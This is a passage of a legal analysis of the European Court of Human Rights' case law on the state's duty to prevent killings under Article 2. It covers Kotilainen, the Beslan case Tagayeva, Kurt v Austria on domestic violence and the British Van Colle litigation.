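But the Court did not say why the inspector's failure went beyond an error of judgment. When a state has proper rules, one official's error of judgment does not normally violate Article 2, and the Court had just found nothing wrong with Finland's rules. The most plausible explanation is that the inspector did not face a difficult choice, because Finnish law required the seizure and other officers had already obtained permission for it.

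### Judge Eicke's objection

Judge Eicke cast the only vote against this finding, according to the European Court of Human Rights' official summary of *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020). He agreed that the Finnish rules were sound and that the police could not have known of a real and immediate risk to life, and he thought the analysis should have stopped there. In his view, the majority had instead created a duty beyond the one in *Osman*, in response to a tragedy whose outcome it already knew.

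Eicke argued mainly from precedent. In Mastromatteo and Maiorano, the state chose to release dangerous criminals from its custody. In the Ukrainian case, it armed its own officer in breach of its own rules. Each time, the state had helped to create the danger by a positive act, with actual or constructive knowledge of it. The Finnish student, he argued, was never under the state's control and appeared to be of good character when he was licensed. Eicke added that in the prison cases the test had always been whether the authorities ought to have known of a real and immediate risk.

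He is right about the last point in principle, and the majority cited no case in which the Court had openly dropped that requirement. But Maiorano supports the majority better than he allowed, because the Court applied the requirement loosely to Izzo. The duty's name is also older than his opinion suggests. The French judgment in Maiorano already used the term *devoir de diligence*, which the European Court of Human Rights (2009) translated as "duty of care" in its English summary. In 2020 the Court for the first time found a breach of that duty after expressly finding that no real and immediate risk was discernible.

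The argument about positive acts is also less decisive than it looks. Finland had authorised the student to buy the gun less than two months before the killings. Eicke answered, correctly, that the inspector had assessed the student properly, but the relatives' strongest complaint was about what happened after new information arrived. Because the police can withdraw a licence, they have continuing power over the danger. They have less control over a licence holder than prison staff have over a prisoner, but considerably more than they had over Paget-Lewis, who had no licence.

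Eicke also worried about fairness to gun owners. A person who loses a gun over something he posted online may have to prove that he is not a threat, which is very hard. This would matter more if the Court had allowed permanent confiscation on slight evidence, but the measure in question was temporary. His concern about the police is stronger. They will have to act on vague material, knowing that the state may have to pay compensation if they are not cautious enough and that they could infringe someone's rights if they seize a gun too readily. Eicke called this a "true lose-lose situation". He also warned against exaggerating the danger from lawful ownership, citing an annual rate of gun homicide of 0.24 per 100,000 people in the European Union, against 4.46 in the United States. The comparison is weak support for his point, since strict licensing may be one reason for the low European figure,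 as he half conceded.

On causation, he identified an inconsistency in the majority's reasoning. The Court repeated the Finnish finding that nobody could say the decision to leave the gun with the killer had caused the killings. Yet it also required the missing precaution to have had a real prospect of changing the outcome, and it awarded one applicant €31,571.97 for lost support from his mother because the violation and the loss were sufficiently connected. The award makes sense, because a man whose only known gun was in police custody would have struggled to shoot ten people the next morning. The majority should have said so instead of endorsing the Finnish court's contrary conclusion.

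Eicke's last objection was that a national parliament may choose to allow seizure of a gun on a low threshold, but that the Court had no basis for demanding this from all 47 states then party to the Convention. The judgment can be read more narrowly, because Finland already had the power to seize the gun and did not use it, so the Court could find a breach without deciding what other states' laws must contain. But the Court described the duty to intervene in general terms, as a consequence of the dangers of firearms, and did not say it depended on Finnish law.

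### How far the duty extends

The European Court of Human Rights has since applied the duty to unlicensed weapons. In *Svrtan v. Croatia* (2024), which became final in March 2025, a couple complained about their son's death. According to the headnote by the Court's Registry, which does not bind the judges, the Croatian authorities had received serious allegations that the perpetrator held illegal weapons and had not acted promptly and decisively. Illegal weapons were widespread in Croatia after the war. The Court held that the authorities had not complied with the special duty of diligence. This weakens any reading of *Kotilainen* that limits the duty to people the state has licensed. The result makes sense, because otherwise a government would owe the public less protection from a man who never applied for a licence than from one who did.

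Both Kotilainen and Svrtan are about firearms, however, and it is less clear what else the duty covers. The Court derived it from its general rules on dangerous activities, which also apply to industrial hazards. That supports extending it to other objects or operations that can kill if misused, but the Court kept referring to the "particularly high" risk from guns. Eicke pointed out that attackers increasingly use vehicles and knives, that drivers also need licences, and that the Grand Chamber had left open whether driving is a particularly dangerous activity. If a licence and a capacity to kill were enough, the duty would apply to every motorist, an issue that soon came up in the road-traffic case of Smiljanić.

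The other two conditions limit the duty more reliably. The authorities must have concrete information about a particular source of danger, and in Kotilainen the Court did not blame them for failing to search health records for such information. They must also be able to respond with a reasonable measure. Taking a gun for a few weeks while the police make inquiries is a small burden on its owner. Locking him up on the same evidence would seriously interfere with his liberty, and nothing in Kotilainen suggests that the Court would have required it. The less a precaution burdens the person subject to it, the weaker the evidence on which the Court seems willing to require it.

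## Tagayeva v Russia: warning of a mass attack

In August 2004 Russian officials had intelligence about a planned attack, unlike the police at Kauhajoki, who were worried about a particular man but had no evidence that he was planning one. The officials did not know which building the attackers would choose. On 1 September more than thirty armed people seized a school in Beslan, a town of about 35,000 in the Russian republic of North Ossetia. They took more than 1,100 hostages, about 800 of them children, and held them for over fifty hours. More than 330 people died.

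In *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017), 409 former hostages and relatives complained to the European Court of Human Rights about almost every stage of these events. The Court found that Russia had breached Article 2 by failing to prevent the attack, planning the rescue badly, using weapons such as flame-throwers and a tank gun, and investigating the deaths inadequately. Only the finding on prevention depends on the Osman test. Gavron and Clifford (2017), in *Victims placed at the centre in Beslan School Siege Judgment*, report that this finding was unanimous and call it particularly novel in a case on this scale. They are not neutral, since their organisation represented many of the applicants and Gavron was one of the lawyers.

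### What officials knew before 1 September

Russia had already suffered a series of attacks that year that the authorities attributed to Chechen separatists under Shamil Basayev or that he claimed. They included a bombing on the Moscow underground in February, which killed more than forty people, and the destruction of two airliners on 24 August, which killed ninety. In mid-August the warnings became more precise.

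| Date in 2004 | Source | Warning or order |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | North Ossetian Interior Ministry | Fighters are moving into the forests on the border between North Ossetia and neighbouring Ingushetia. They plan to seize a civilian building with hostages in North Ossetia and demand that troops leave Chechnya. |
| 22 August | Ingush Interior Ministry | All staff go on heightened alert. Local police must check trucks and ask hunters and forest workers about suspicious men. |
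| 25 August | Ingush Interior Ministry | Police must take special measures to protect schools and other educational facilities against terrorist acts. |
| 27 August | North Ossetian Interior Ministry | Police must increase patrols at school ceremonies on 1 September, guard against hostage-taking near the Ingush border and inform school administrations. |
| 31 August | Ingush Interior Ministry | Intelligence points to a possible attack on educational facilities at the start of the school year. |

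On 25, 27 and 28 August, the North Ossetian ministry also sent its local departments telexes about security on 1 September. Russian schools open the year that day with a ceremony called the Day of Knowledge, which parents and younger children attend. The Court cited no warning that named Beslan or its School No. 1.

During these days the attackers were camping and training in the Malgobek District of Ingushetia. Officials later disagreed about whether anyone had known. The head of the Beslan police testified that information had arrived in August about armed groups gathering near a village in that area. The former head of the Federal Security Service (FSB) in Ingushetia denied having information about a group in the district. The Court accepted that the authorities had known.

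Early on 1 September the group crossed into North Ossetia in a truck. A police major, who was alone, stopped it for inspection at about 7.30 a.m. The attackers disarmed him, took his car and drove at least 35 kilometres to Beslan. Shortly after 9 a.m. they surrounded the ceremony at School No. 1, which stood next door to the district police station.

### What the Court found missing

The Court saw no sign that the authorities in Ingushetia had tried to deal with the group where it was training. A jury had acquitted the Malgobek police chief and his deputy of negligence, but the Court was judging the conduct of the state as a whole rather than the guilt of individuals.

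The North Ossetian police had organised vehicle checks and blocked some minor routes. According to the Beslan police chief, the border in his district was 57 kilometres long and mostly unguarded, and local people often removed the barriers. A deputy interior minister admitted that the police lacked the staff to watch the crossing points and the money for the works. The Court acknowledged that local resources were insufficient but did not accept this as an excuse. It found no evidence that anybody at regional level had taken the shortage into account.

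A single officer, Fatima D., was responsible for a gathering of more than 1,000 people at the school. She had no gun and no mobile phone. When a mother told her about a strange truck, she ran to the staffroom to telephone the police, and the attackers surrounded her as she picked up the phone. A senior officer admitted that, unlike in previous years, the police had posted no patrol at the school. Russian experts found that two other officers had left to secure the route of the North Ossetian president's convoy. The Court concluded that security was weaker than usual, although the ministry had ordered it to be strengthened for that day.

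The Court also found no information that anyone had warned the school administration, as the ministry's plan of 27 August required, or the families. Many parents brought children below school age because they expected a family celebration. A public warning would not have needed extra officers or a search of the forest, although it might have frightened people and alerted the attackers that the authorities knew of their plan.

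Finally, nobody senior was in charge. The Court thought that the authorities should have set up a coordinating structure to assess the threat, allocate resources and keep in touch with officers in the field. North Ossetia formally had a similar body, a group for preventing terrorist acts that the interior minister had created on 11 August, but its head could not recall in court any details of what it did before the siege. The head of the FSB in Beslan testified that he had not known about the August telexes.

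The government argued that the federal authorities had taken all necessary precautions and that the local police had let them down. It relied on an expert report that a Russian court had declared invalid in 2006. This defence could not succeed because the state is also responsible for its local officers, and the lack of central coordination was a failure above the local level. According to Gavron and Clifford, the government disclosed the internal directives to show that it had taken preventive measures. The directives also proved what it had known about the threat.

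The Court counted the ministries' knowledge as the state's knowledge, although the local police were not fully aware of the threat. In Kotilainen, by contrast, a distant police department had heard of the student's earlier plan for a school shooting, but the Court did not hold this against Finland. The two outcomes are consistent because the Finnish information was six years old and concerned a plan the student had not carried out. The Russian warnings were a few days old, and the ministries had sent them to the police who were supposed to act on them.

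### A risk to a class of places

The Court recalled the Osman test and its extension to the general public in Mastromatteo, then asked whether the authorities should have recognised a real and immediate risk to the pupils, staff and visitors of School No. 1 in particular. It answered for a wider group, finding a real and immediate risk to "the potential target population", which included children and their families at Day of Knowledge celebrations in the area. It expected protective measures to cover every educational facility in the districts concerned.

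The applicants argued that School No. 1 was an obvious target because it was the largest in the town. The Court did not need this argument and was wise not to rely on it, because a school's size looks like a much better clue after attackers have chosen it than it did before.

Considering a class of schools instead of one school affects what "real" means. The attackers could seize only one or a few buildings, so the chance that they would come to any particular school may have been quite low. The Court assessed the chance that they would attack some school, which was much higher. If risk were assessed school by school, a threat to a hundred schools would create no duty to protect any of them, while the same threat to one school would.

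The Court relied on the ministries' own information and on three earlier attacks that fitted the same pattern, without estimating a probability. Chechen separatists had seized more than 1,500 people in a hospital in Budennovsk in 1995, patients and staff in a maternity ward in Kizlyar in 1996, and an audience of more than 800 in a Moscow theatre in 2002. These attacks made the 2004 warnings credible and showed that a hostage-taking of this kind was likely to kill many people, so the authorities could not treat it as a threat to liberty alone.

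The risk counted as immediate mainly because the ceremony had a fixed date. The Court noted that officials had considered the threat imminent enough to put the security forces on high alert. It found that they had enough information "at least several days in advance", so a risk can be immediate some days before the expected harm. It did not say whether the telex of 18 August, two weeks before the siege, would have been enough by itself. That telex gave a region and a method but no date, and its reference to Budennovsk suggested a hospital as much as a school.

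One step in the Court's reasoning is weak because it overstates expert evidence. Two British policing experts, commissioned by the applicants' lawyers and working from open sources, thought the detail in the telexes indicated that the authorities "might" have had an informant in the group. The Court reported this as the view that further information "should have been available" from covert sources, which nothing in the experts' report justifies. The mistake does not undermine the result, because the Court went on to say that the known threat required measures in any event.

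### "Sufficiently specific" information

The Court described the authorities' information as "sufficiently specific" but did not define the phrase. The information covered the method of attack, the type of target, the area, the date and roughly where the attackers were gathering. The telex did not name any of the attackers, so the duty does not depend on knowing their identities, although some earlier cases about prisoners might suggest that it does.

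The Court said that because the advance information was relatively specific, the authorities had a sufficient degree of control over the situation in the days before the ceremony. A sensible reading is that information is specific enough when officials can use it to direct reasonable measures at a limited number of places, people or routes during a limited time. The size of the threat also counts, since the Court mentioned magnitude together with predictability and imminence when it explained why all the schools in the area needed protection.

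Alexander Dzasokhov, then president of North Ossetia, believed that too much low-quality intelligence had circulated before the attack, which made it difficult to react. This is a serious objection, because a judge who reads the telexes after the siege sees the ones that proved right, and the Court did not examine how many other warnings had come to nothing. If North Ossetia's police had received a similar warning every week, the August warnings would have looked much less remarkable at the time.

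Here, however, officials had already decided which warning to take seriously. They had put the police on alert and ordered measures for schools on a particular day. The main criticism was that they did not make sure the orders were carried out, and a flood of poor intelligence does not explain that failure. The case would have been harder if officials had compared the same telex with others and reasonably concluded that it was unreliable.

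### Discretion in counter-terrorism

The Court said it was acutely aware of the difficulties of fighting terrorism and the dangers of hindsight. It distinguished political choices, which it does not supervise, from operational decisions that directly affect the right to life. It also accepted that the police need discretion because they have information that the public does not, particularly when they are dealing with secretive networks whose members are willing to die. Whether to guard the likely targets or break up the group was a tactical choice for the authorities.

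The measures the authorities chose still had to be capable, "when judged reasonably", of preventing or minimising the known risk, and Russia had not done enough. The two experts had suggested postponing the start of term near the border, which they admitted was unprecedented, and highly visible deployments on roads and at schools. The Court did not require any of these measures in particular, or proof that better security would have defeated thirty heavily armed attackers. The experts said that no security measure could guarantee their defeat, but that an adequate police response might have held them off long enough for many people to escape.

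In its reasoning on prevention, the Court did not repeat the Osman warning against an impossible or disproportionate burden. It had little need to, because telling the headteacher about the threat, giving an officer a radio and keeping the normal patrol at the school would have been light burdens even for a badly staffed police force.

### How vague could the warning have been?

In the earlier case of Finogenov, which concerned the Moscow theatre siege, the Court declared the complaint about prevention inadmissible because there was no evidence that the authorities had any specific information about the hostage-taking. By 2002 they knew that Chechen separatists had seized a hospital and a maternity ward, but knowing of this pattern was not enough, just as a general pattern of murders had not been enough in the case of the Turkish lawyer.

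Finogenov is an easy case, however, because officials seem to have had no warning of that plot. Later case law has done little to settle cases where officials had some warning, but less than at Beslan. The Court Registry's guide to terrorism cases (European Court of Human Rights, 2025) treats Tagayeva as the application of Osman to terrorist threats. The only later case it mentions on the duty to protect people from terrorism is *Ribcheva and Others v. Bulgaria* (2021), which concerns the lives of state agents, including special police squads on dangerous operations. The guide is selective, so there may be other decisions, but it cites no leading judgment on a warning more general than the one at Beslan.

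A missing detail would probably have mattered more for some measures than for others. If the Russian authorities had known everything except the date, they could hardly have kept armed officers at every school indefinitely. The Beslan police chief testified that it was difficult to keep staff on alert for long. But the authorities could still have searched for the group in the Malgobek forests, and a known camp of armed men preparing a massacre would have remained a strong reason to act at once. If they had not known the type of target, they would also have had to consider hospitals, markets and stations. Guarding every site would have been impractical, but road checks would have been just as useful.

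Omitting the location of both the attackers and the target from the warning would matter more. If the only warning had been that separatists intended to attack a school somewhere in Russia that autumn, officials could easily have alerted headteachers and asked local police to be careful. But it is doubtful that the Court would have called the risk immediate, because its reasoning relied on a particular date, a limited area and several days in which the authorities had some control. A raised national alert level, based on the general hostility of an armed movement, would be even weaker evidence of an immediate risk and much closer to what Russia knew before the theatre siege.

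## Kurt v Austria: what counts as immediate

The risk at Beslan was immediate largely because the school ceremony had a set date. In domestic violence cases the police rarely have a date, although the danger often recurs and grows for years. But most violent husbands never kill anyone, so the police cannot treat every report as notice of a murder.

### Objections to the word

In *Valiulienė v. Lithuania* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights considered domestic violence under Article 3 of the Convention, which forbids torture and ill-treatment. In a separate opinion, Judge Pinto de Albuquerque wrote that by the time a risk is immediate "it is often too late for the State to intervene". He thought it artificial to require immediacy when most domestic violence recurs and escalates. According to Ratniece (2019), he believed the duty to act should arise as soon as the risk is present.

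In *Talpis v. Italy* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights kept the word "immediate" but loosened its meaning. Italian police had intervened twice in one night over the same man, who was drunk and had a police record, before he killed his son and tried to kill his wife. The Court held that authorities must assess the risk in the context of domestic violence, taking particular account of repeated episodes within the family. It found that they should have known he was a real danger to his wife, "the imminent materialisation of which could not be excluded". That is a much lower standard than a danger officials should expect, and it would cover many men who never kill. In *Case of Talpis v. Italy Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judge Spano* (2017), Spano warned against placing unrealistic burdens on police officers. In *The ECtHR Talpis v. Italy Judgment*, De Vido (2017) asked whether the Court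 had begun to challenge the Osman test itself.

The Chamber that first decided *Kurt v. Austria* did not follow Talpis. On 4 July 2019 its seven judges unanimously found no violation of Article 2, applying the Osman test in its 1998 form without mentioning the context of domestic violence. Judge Hüseynov accepted the result but not the method. He argued in *Case of Kurt v. Austria Concurring Opinion of Judge Hüseynov* (2019) that in domestic violence cases the duty arises when the risk to life "is present, even if it is not imminent", or that the Court should at least interpret immediacy flexibly. Five days after the judgment, another Chamber repeated the Talpis approach in *Volodina v. Russia*. Ratniece complained that national authorities could no longer be certain which standard applied. The mother in Kurt asked for the case to be referred to the Grand Chamber, which accepted it.

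### Three days in May 2012

Senay Kurt first called the Austrian police in July 2010, after her husband, whom the Court calls E., had beaten her. They barred him from the home for two weeks, and he seems to have complied. In January 2011 a court convicted him of bodily harm and dangerous threats and gave him a three-month suspended sentence.

On Tuesday 22 May 2012 she filed for divorce and went to the police with a counsellor. She told an experienced officer that E. had choked and raped her the previous Saturday, when they argued about separating. She said that his gambling had resumed and that since March he had threatened every day to kill her, kill the children in front of her or hang himself. The children, a boy of eight and his younger sister, told the police that he slapped them.

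The police photographed her injuries, questioned E. and found no gun registered in his name. That afternoon they barred him from the family home and from her parents' flat, and took his keys. The law at the time did not allow them to bar him from the children's school. A prosecutor opened criminal proceedings but left E. at liberty.

In *Kurt v Austria*, E. went to the school on Friday morning and asked his son's teacher if he could speak to the boy alone and give him some money. Nobody had told her about the family's problems, and she agreed. He shot the boy in the basement and then killed himself in his car. The boy died two days later. According to Weinberger (2021), E. had acquired the gun a few days before the shooting.

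Kurt sued the state and lost. The Vienna Court of Appeal held that general knowledge about higher rates of homicide during divorce was not decisive without specific information about her husband.

### What the Court said and did not say about "immediate"

Kurt argued that the Osman test suited single incidents better than continuing abuse. D.i.Re, a network of Italian women's organisations, asked the Court to require only a "present risk". The European Human Rights Advocacy Centre and Equality Now proposed treating a risk as immediate once violence had occurred and the threat continued, possibly from the victim's first report.

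In *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights adopted neither proposal. It kept the word "immediate", which in its view "does not lend itself to a precise definition", and explained how to apply it to domestic violence. The authorities must consider that such violence often comes in cycles that become more frequent, intense and dangerous. Where violence is clearly escalating, the perpetrator's behaviour may become more predictable. The authorities must take the research on these patterns into account even after they have issued a barring order. A risk can therefore be immediate "even if the exact time and place of an attack could not be predicted".

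This corrects the Vienna court on one point. Research on abusive relationships cannot by itself show that a particular man will kill, but officials must use it to interpret what they know about him.

The Court presented its flexible reading as a description of earlier judgments. In *Opuz v. Turkey* (2009), there had been six reported episodes of domestic violence, and the husband was wandering around his wife's property with knives and guns before he killed her mother. In *Talpis*, the police had seen the man twice that night. Both men gave visible warning shortly before the attack, so neither case shows how long a risk can last and still be immediate.

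The Grand Chamber set no limit in days or weeks, and it did not say how likely death must be. It cited, without adopting, a definition from the explanatory report to the Istanbul Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on violence against women. There "immediate danger" covers any situation of domestic violence in which harm is imminent, or has already happened and is likely to happen again. That definition was written for emergency barring orders, which the police may issue to prevent further violence. If the Court applied it to Article 2, the word "immediate" would exclude very few cases of domestic violence, and the test would depend on whether the risk was one of death.

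The Court's wording, like the British judges' phrase "present and continuing", fits a danger that already exists better than one about to strike. But the Court ended its guidance by repeating that the authorities must not carry an impossible or disproportionate burden, and it tied its flexibility on immediacy to the "specific features" of domestic violence.

### The duty to assess the risk

Officials who ask no questions may never learn of a real and immediate risk. In domestic violence cases, the Grand Chamber therefore required the authorities to assess the risk of death "in order to be in a position to know" whether it exists. An allegation of domestic violence is enough to start this duty, even if the victim has not proved that her life is in danger.

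The assessment must be autonomous and proactive, so the authorities cannot rely only on the victim's view of the danger. They must ask her the relevant questions and collect information from other agencies. The Court does not treat a victim's withdrawal of a complaint or return to the perpetrator as proof that she is safe. The assessment must also be comprehensive, covering everyone in the family who may be at risk, because the danger can differ from one person to another. The Court expects the authorities to keep some basic record of the assessment and tell the victim the result.

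All 42 countries that the Court surveyed carried out some kind of risk assessment in these cases, and 26 used standardised tools designed for domestic violence. The Court recommended checklists based on sound research but did not require them. Judge Koskelo, whose concurring opinion seven other judges joined, warned that officials might fill in a form as a bureaucratic routine or overlook a danger that was not on it.

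Stoyanova distinguishes different meanings of "ought to have known", and this one is based on what officials would have learned from a proper inquiry. The seven dissenting judges in Kurt, who agreed with the general principles, said that only a state that has made such an assessment may be justified in claiming that it did not know of a real and immediate risk.

It is less clear whether a bad assessment violates Article 2 by itself. The Grand Chamber said it would examine both the assessment and any measures that a risk required. Koskelo thought the Court could not find a violation based on a failure that had no causal relevance to the risk. On that view, an applicant must still show that a proper assessment would have revealed a deadly risk, which may be difficult if the police never collected the evidence.

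### Proportionate measures

If the assessment reveals a real and immediate risk to life, the authorities must take measures that are adequate and proportionate to it. The law must give them enough measures to choose from. They can share information with schools and child protection services, for example, or restrict where the perpetrator may go.

Detention is much harder to justify. Under Article 5, which protects liberty, the police may detain someone to prevent an offence only if that offence is concrete and specific, particularly in its place, time and victims. The Court has accepted such detention only for very short periods, four hours in one case and eight in another. Pre-trial detention requires a reasonable suspicion that the person has already committed an offence.

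The flexible reading of "immediate" therefore has a limited effect on detention. The police may have a duty to protect a woman even if nobody can predict when or where her husband will attack, but the same uncertainty prevents them from detaining him to stop the attack. The Grand Chamber held that if authorities cannot meet the national standard for pre-trial detention, they must still take less intrusive measures that respond to the risk.

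A state can also lose a case for restricting a suspect. In *Giuliano Germano v. Italy* (2023), the Court found that a police caution in stalking-prevention proceedings had violated a man's right to private life. Judge Sabato, who had voted with the majority in *Kurt*, wrote in an opinion that some principles in the *Germano* ruling might weaken protection against gender-based violence.

### Ten votes to seven

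The majority found that the Austrian police had assessed the risk properly. They had questioned everyone directly involved on the day of the report, checked E.'s record and noted the escalation and the divorce. They had not assessed the risk to the children separately, but the majority thought that doing so would not have changed anything. E. had aimed his violence and threats mainly at his wife, and nothing indicated a risk to the children at school. On the information available, it did not seem likely that he would obtain a gun, go to the school and kill his son. The Grand Chamber found no violation of Article 2, by ten votes to seven.

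The seven dissenters, led by Judge Turković, thought the police had assessed the wrong risk. The police assessment was designed to decide whether to issue a barring order, which required only a risk of further violence. Nobody had assessed the risk that E. would kill his children, although their mother had reported his threats to kill them. The police had checked the gun register but had not asked her whether he had a gun. They had also overlooked his gambling, his mental health problems and his talk of suicide, and had given too little weight to the choking. The dissenters cited research that people whose partners have strangled them are seven times as likely to be killed. They also objected to protecting the children only in certain buildings, since violence is "person-dependent, not place-dependent".

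Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. The figures on strangulation and guns concern adult victims, mostly women, and a sevenfold increase in a small risk can still leave death unlikely. The Austrian police issued 7,647 barring orders in 2012, and many of the men who received them presumably showed several of the same warning signs. The dissenters did not explain how the police should have picked E out from among them.

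The dissenting judges were more persuasive about the threats. The majority treated E.'s threat to kill the children as an indirect threat against their mother, but a man who says he will kill a child to punish his wife is still threatening the child's life. The majority itself noted that perpetrators may use deadly violence against children as the ultimate punishment of a partner.

The majority's claim that a separate assessment would have changed nothing is also doubtful, because it relied on information from the assessment the police did make. Kurt said that if the police had asked about weapons, she would have told them that E. had repeatedly boasted of how easily he could get a weapon. The Court had reasoned similarly in Osman, when it decided that better police records would not have exposed the danger sooner.

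The dissenters accepted that the prosecutor had not acted unlawfully in leaving E. at liberty. They said the authorities could instead have told Kurt how dangerous the police thought he was, advised her to move to a shelter with the children, and arranged protection at the school. The majority agreed that telling the school promptly would have been desirable, but only in retrospect, and noted that Austrian law did not then provide for it. The lack of a legal provision is a weak reason, since a state must also have adequate laws. A phone call to the school would have taken little effort, although it would have revealed private allegations about E. The government argued that Kurt could have applied for a court order covering the school, and that in 2012 courts had granted 117 such orders on the day of the application. The dissenters did not think that a mother who feared for her children's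 lives should have to go to court to protect them.

Austria has since changed its law. From September 2013 the police could bar a violent parent from a child's school, and since 2020 they can order him to stay 100 metres away from the child. The dissenters saw these reforms as implicit recognition that the old law was flawed. Relying on that view would be unwise, because a government that expects its reforms to count against it has a reason not to make them.

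Weinberger, who was involved in a women's campaign group's submission to the Court, accuses the Grand Chamber majority of victim-blaming. That criticism fits the Chamber better, because it had counted it against Kurt that she waited three days to report the rape. The Grand Chamber did not repeat that argument, though it mentioned that neither she nor her counsellor had thought a complete ban on contact justified.

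The flexible reading of "immediate" did not affect the result. The majority found no discernible risk to the boy's life, so it hardly mattered how soon the risk might have materialised. Even Hüseynov, who would have dropped the immediacy requirement, had found it difficult to see a violation. This weakens the proposal in Freller's master's thesis, *Behind Closed Doors* (2024), to omit immediacy in order to protect children better. Kurt's son needed officials to take the threats against him more seriously, and dropping immediacy from the test would not have ensured that.

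### Judgments since Kurt

Several later applicants have won under the same principles. The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 2 Domestic violence* (2025), a non-binding Registry note updated to 31 August 2025, lists violations of Article 2 in Tkhelidze (2021), A and B (2022) and Gaidukevich (2023), all against Georgia, and in Y and Others v. Bulgaria and Landi v. Italy (both 2022). In Y and Others, the Court clarified how to examine the duty to prevent a killing after Kurt. The list is selective and omits the most recent judgments, so it does not show how often states win. Kurt is the only case on the list in which the Court examined the duty to prevent a killing and found no violation.

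In *N.D. v. Switzerland* (2025), the Court criticised the authorities for not adequately assessing the risk to the applicant's life. It also found that the services had not coordinated sufficiently and that Swiss law had gaps. It thought further measures would have had a real chance of changing the course of events or reducing the harm. In *Kurt*, by contrast, the majority had accepted a gap in the law as part of the reason nobody told the school.

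The principles on risk assessment now also matter under Article 3 and Article 8, the right to private and family life. In a 2022 case about the ending of a restraining order, the European Court of Human Rights found no violation, but dissenting judges objected that the national courts had not followed the Court's standards on risk assessment. This suggests that the judges still disagree about how strictly to apply those standards.

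All these cases concern domestic violence or violence against women. The Court has cited Kurt in a pollution case, but that does not by itself make the flexible reading a general rule. In Kurt, the Court relied on research showing that family violence often escalates in a recognisable way, and on previous violence by a known person. An applicant in another field would need a similar basis for saying that a danger was already present and likely to grow. Tagayeva separately supports flexibility, because the risk there was immediate several days before the attack, but the Russian authorities had information about the date.

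## From Van Colle to Rabone: how likely death must be

In Kurt the Grand Chamber did not say how likely death must be before a risk counts as real. British judges have been more specific, because the Human Rights Act 1998 lets people sue public authorities in British courts for breaching the Convention. These courts have applied the Osman test to police forces, a public inquiry and psychiatric hospitals. Some judges have described the threshold as very high, but the Supreme Court has found that a chance of death perhaps as low as one in twenty met it.

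### Soldiers summoned to Londonderry

On Bloody Sunday, 30 January 1972, British soldiers shot dead thirteen people in Londonderry, Northern Ireland. A tribunal under Lord Saville later investigated the killings and wanted between 200 and 400 soldiers and former soldiers to give evidence in the city's Guildhall. The soldiers feared attacks by republican groups that had rejected the ceasefire, and asked to testify in Great Britain. The tribunal applied the Osman test, concluded that police protection would leave no real and immediate risk to their lives in either place, and told them to testify in Londonderry.

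In *Lord Saville of Newdigate and Others v Widgery Soldiers and Others* (2001), the Court of Appeal held that the tribunal had used the wrong test. The court described the risk in Osman as "a very high degree of risk", and thought that a much smaller one engaged Article 2 when an authority was itself about to expose people to danger. It called looking for a phrase to fix the threshold "a search for a chimaera". Instead, it weighed the soldiers' fears, and the grounds for them, against the harm to the inquiry if the soldiers testified elsewhere.

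The soldiers won, even though the police had rated the threat to them as moderate, towards the lower end of the scale, and nobody had attacked a party or witness at legal proceedings in Northern Ireland for 30 years. But dissident republicans had been responsible for 12 major incidents between February 2000 and June 2001, particularly in Londonderry, and the police could not have kept the soldiers' routes secret for months.

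The words "very high" mattered little to this decision. The judges needed only to find that the Osman threshold was higher than the one they wanted for the soldiers, and they did not say how much higher or explain why they used those words.

### The murder of Giles Van Colle

In September 1999 the optometrist Giles Van Colle hired a man calling himself Lee Jordan, whose real name was Daniel Brougham. In April 2000 the police charged Brougham with three offences involving optical equipment worth about £4,000, of which about £500 worth was Van Colle's. Van Colle was to be a prosecution witness. The European Court of Human Rights set out what happened next in *Van Colle v. The United Kingdom* (2012).

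Brougham offered other witnesses money not to testify. On 13 October 2000 he telephoned Van Colle, said he knew where Van Colle, his businesses and his parents were, and told him he would be in danger if he did not drop the charges. Van Colle reported this to Detective Constable Ridley, who took a statement but did not contact or arrest Brougham. At the end of the month fires damaged a car and an outbuilding connected with another witness, who asked Ridley whether Brougham could be responsible, but Ridley thought it unlikely. On 9 November Brougham made a second, abusive call to Van Colle. Ridley arranged to take a statement about it on 23 November and meant to arrest Brougham afterwards. On the evening of 22 November Brougham shot Van Colle dead as he left work.

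A police disciplinary panel found that Ridley had not done his job conscientiously and fined him five days' pay. When Van Colle's parents sued, he accepted in court that the October call had indicated a risk to their son's life and that he should have realised this at the time. The trial judge found a breach of Article 2. She thought the ordinary Osman threshold was too high for Van Colle because the state had put him in danger by making him a witness. The Court of Appeal approved this reasoning, which built on the soldiers' case.

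In *Chief Constable of the Hertfordshire Police v Van Colle* (2008), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed the decision. Lord Bingham held that the European Court had laid down one test, whatever the victim's status. He relied on an earlier ruling about police officers who wanted anonymity at another inquiry. According to the New Law Journal's report of that ruling, *In re Officer L* (2007), the threshold is high and does not vary with the kind of act the authority is considering.

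Lord Hope gave the fullest reason for a single standard. He said the European Court had built the concern about excessive burdens on the authorities into the definition of the duty, instead of leaving judges to weigh it case by case, so the limits in that definition always applied. He would have confined the soldiers' case to its own facts. Lord Brown, in the same House of Lords ruling, thought Van Colle's status as a witness mattered only so far as it made Brougham more likely to carry out his threat.

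Treating the two situations alike ignores that an authority about to send someone into danger can often protect him simply by not sending him, whereas the police cannot cancel a criminal's plans. The Law Lords did not really deny this. Bingham had no doubt that the soldiers deserved to win, and Brown thought ordinary public law, which requires authorities to act fairly and proportionately, justified the result without Article 2.

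### Why the parents lost

Bingham asked whether Ridley, making a reasonable and informed judgment on what he knew, should have appreciated that there was a real and immediate risk to Van Colle's life. The theft was minor and unlikely to lead to prison. The only hint of violence in Brougham's record was a conviction for common assault seven years earlier. The October call was plainly intimidation, but it contained no explicit threat to kill, and Bingham thought Ridley could reasonably see the chance of Brougham acting on it as "remote". Nobody had concluded at the time that the fires were arson. Ridley had never heard about some of the most worrying events, including a fire in Van Colle's own car.

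The trial judge thought that Ridley would have learned more if he had investigated the fires and questioned the other witnesses. Bingham rightly answered that a minor theft does not merit the sort of inquiry that follows a murder, but the trial judge had asked for much less. Two witnesses in one case had reported improper approaches, and a few phone calls to the others would have shown whether there was a pattern. Bingham was more convincing about Ridley's concession in court. A conscientious officer who knows the outcome will blame himself for more than he could have foreseen. The disciplinary panel thought that Ridley should have arrested Brougham, but did not suggest that he should have expected a killing.

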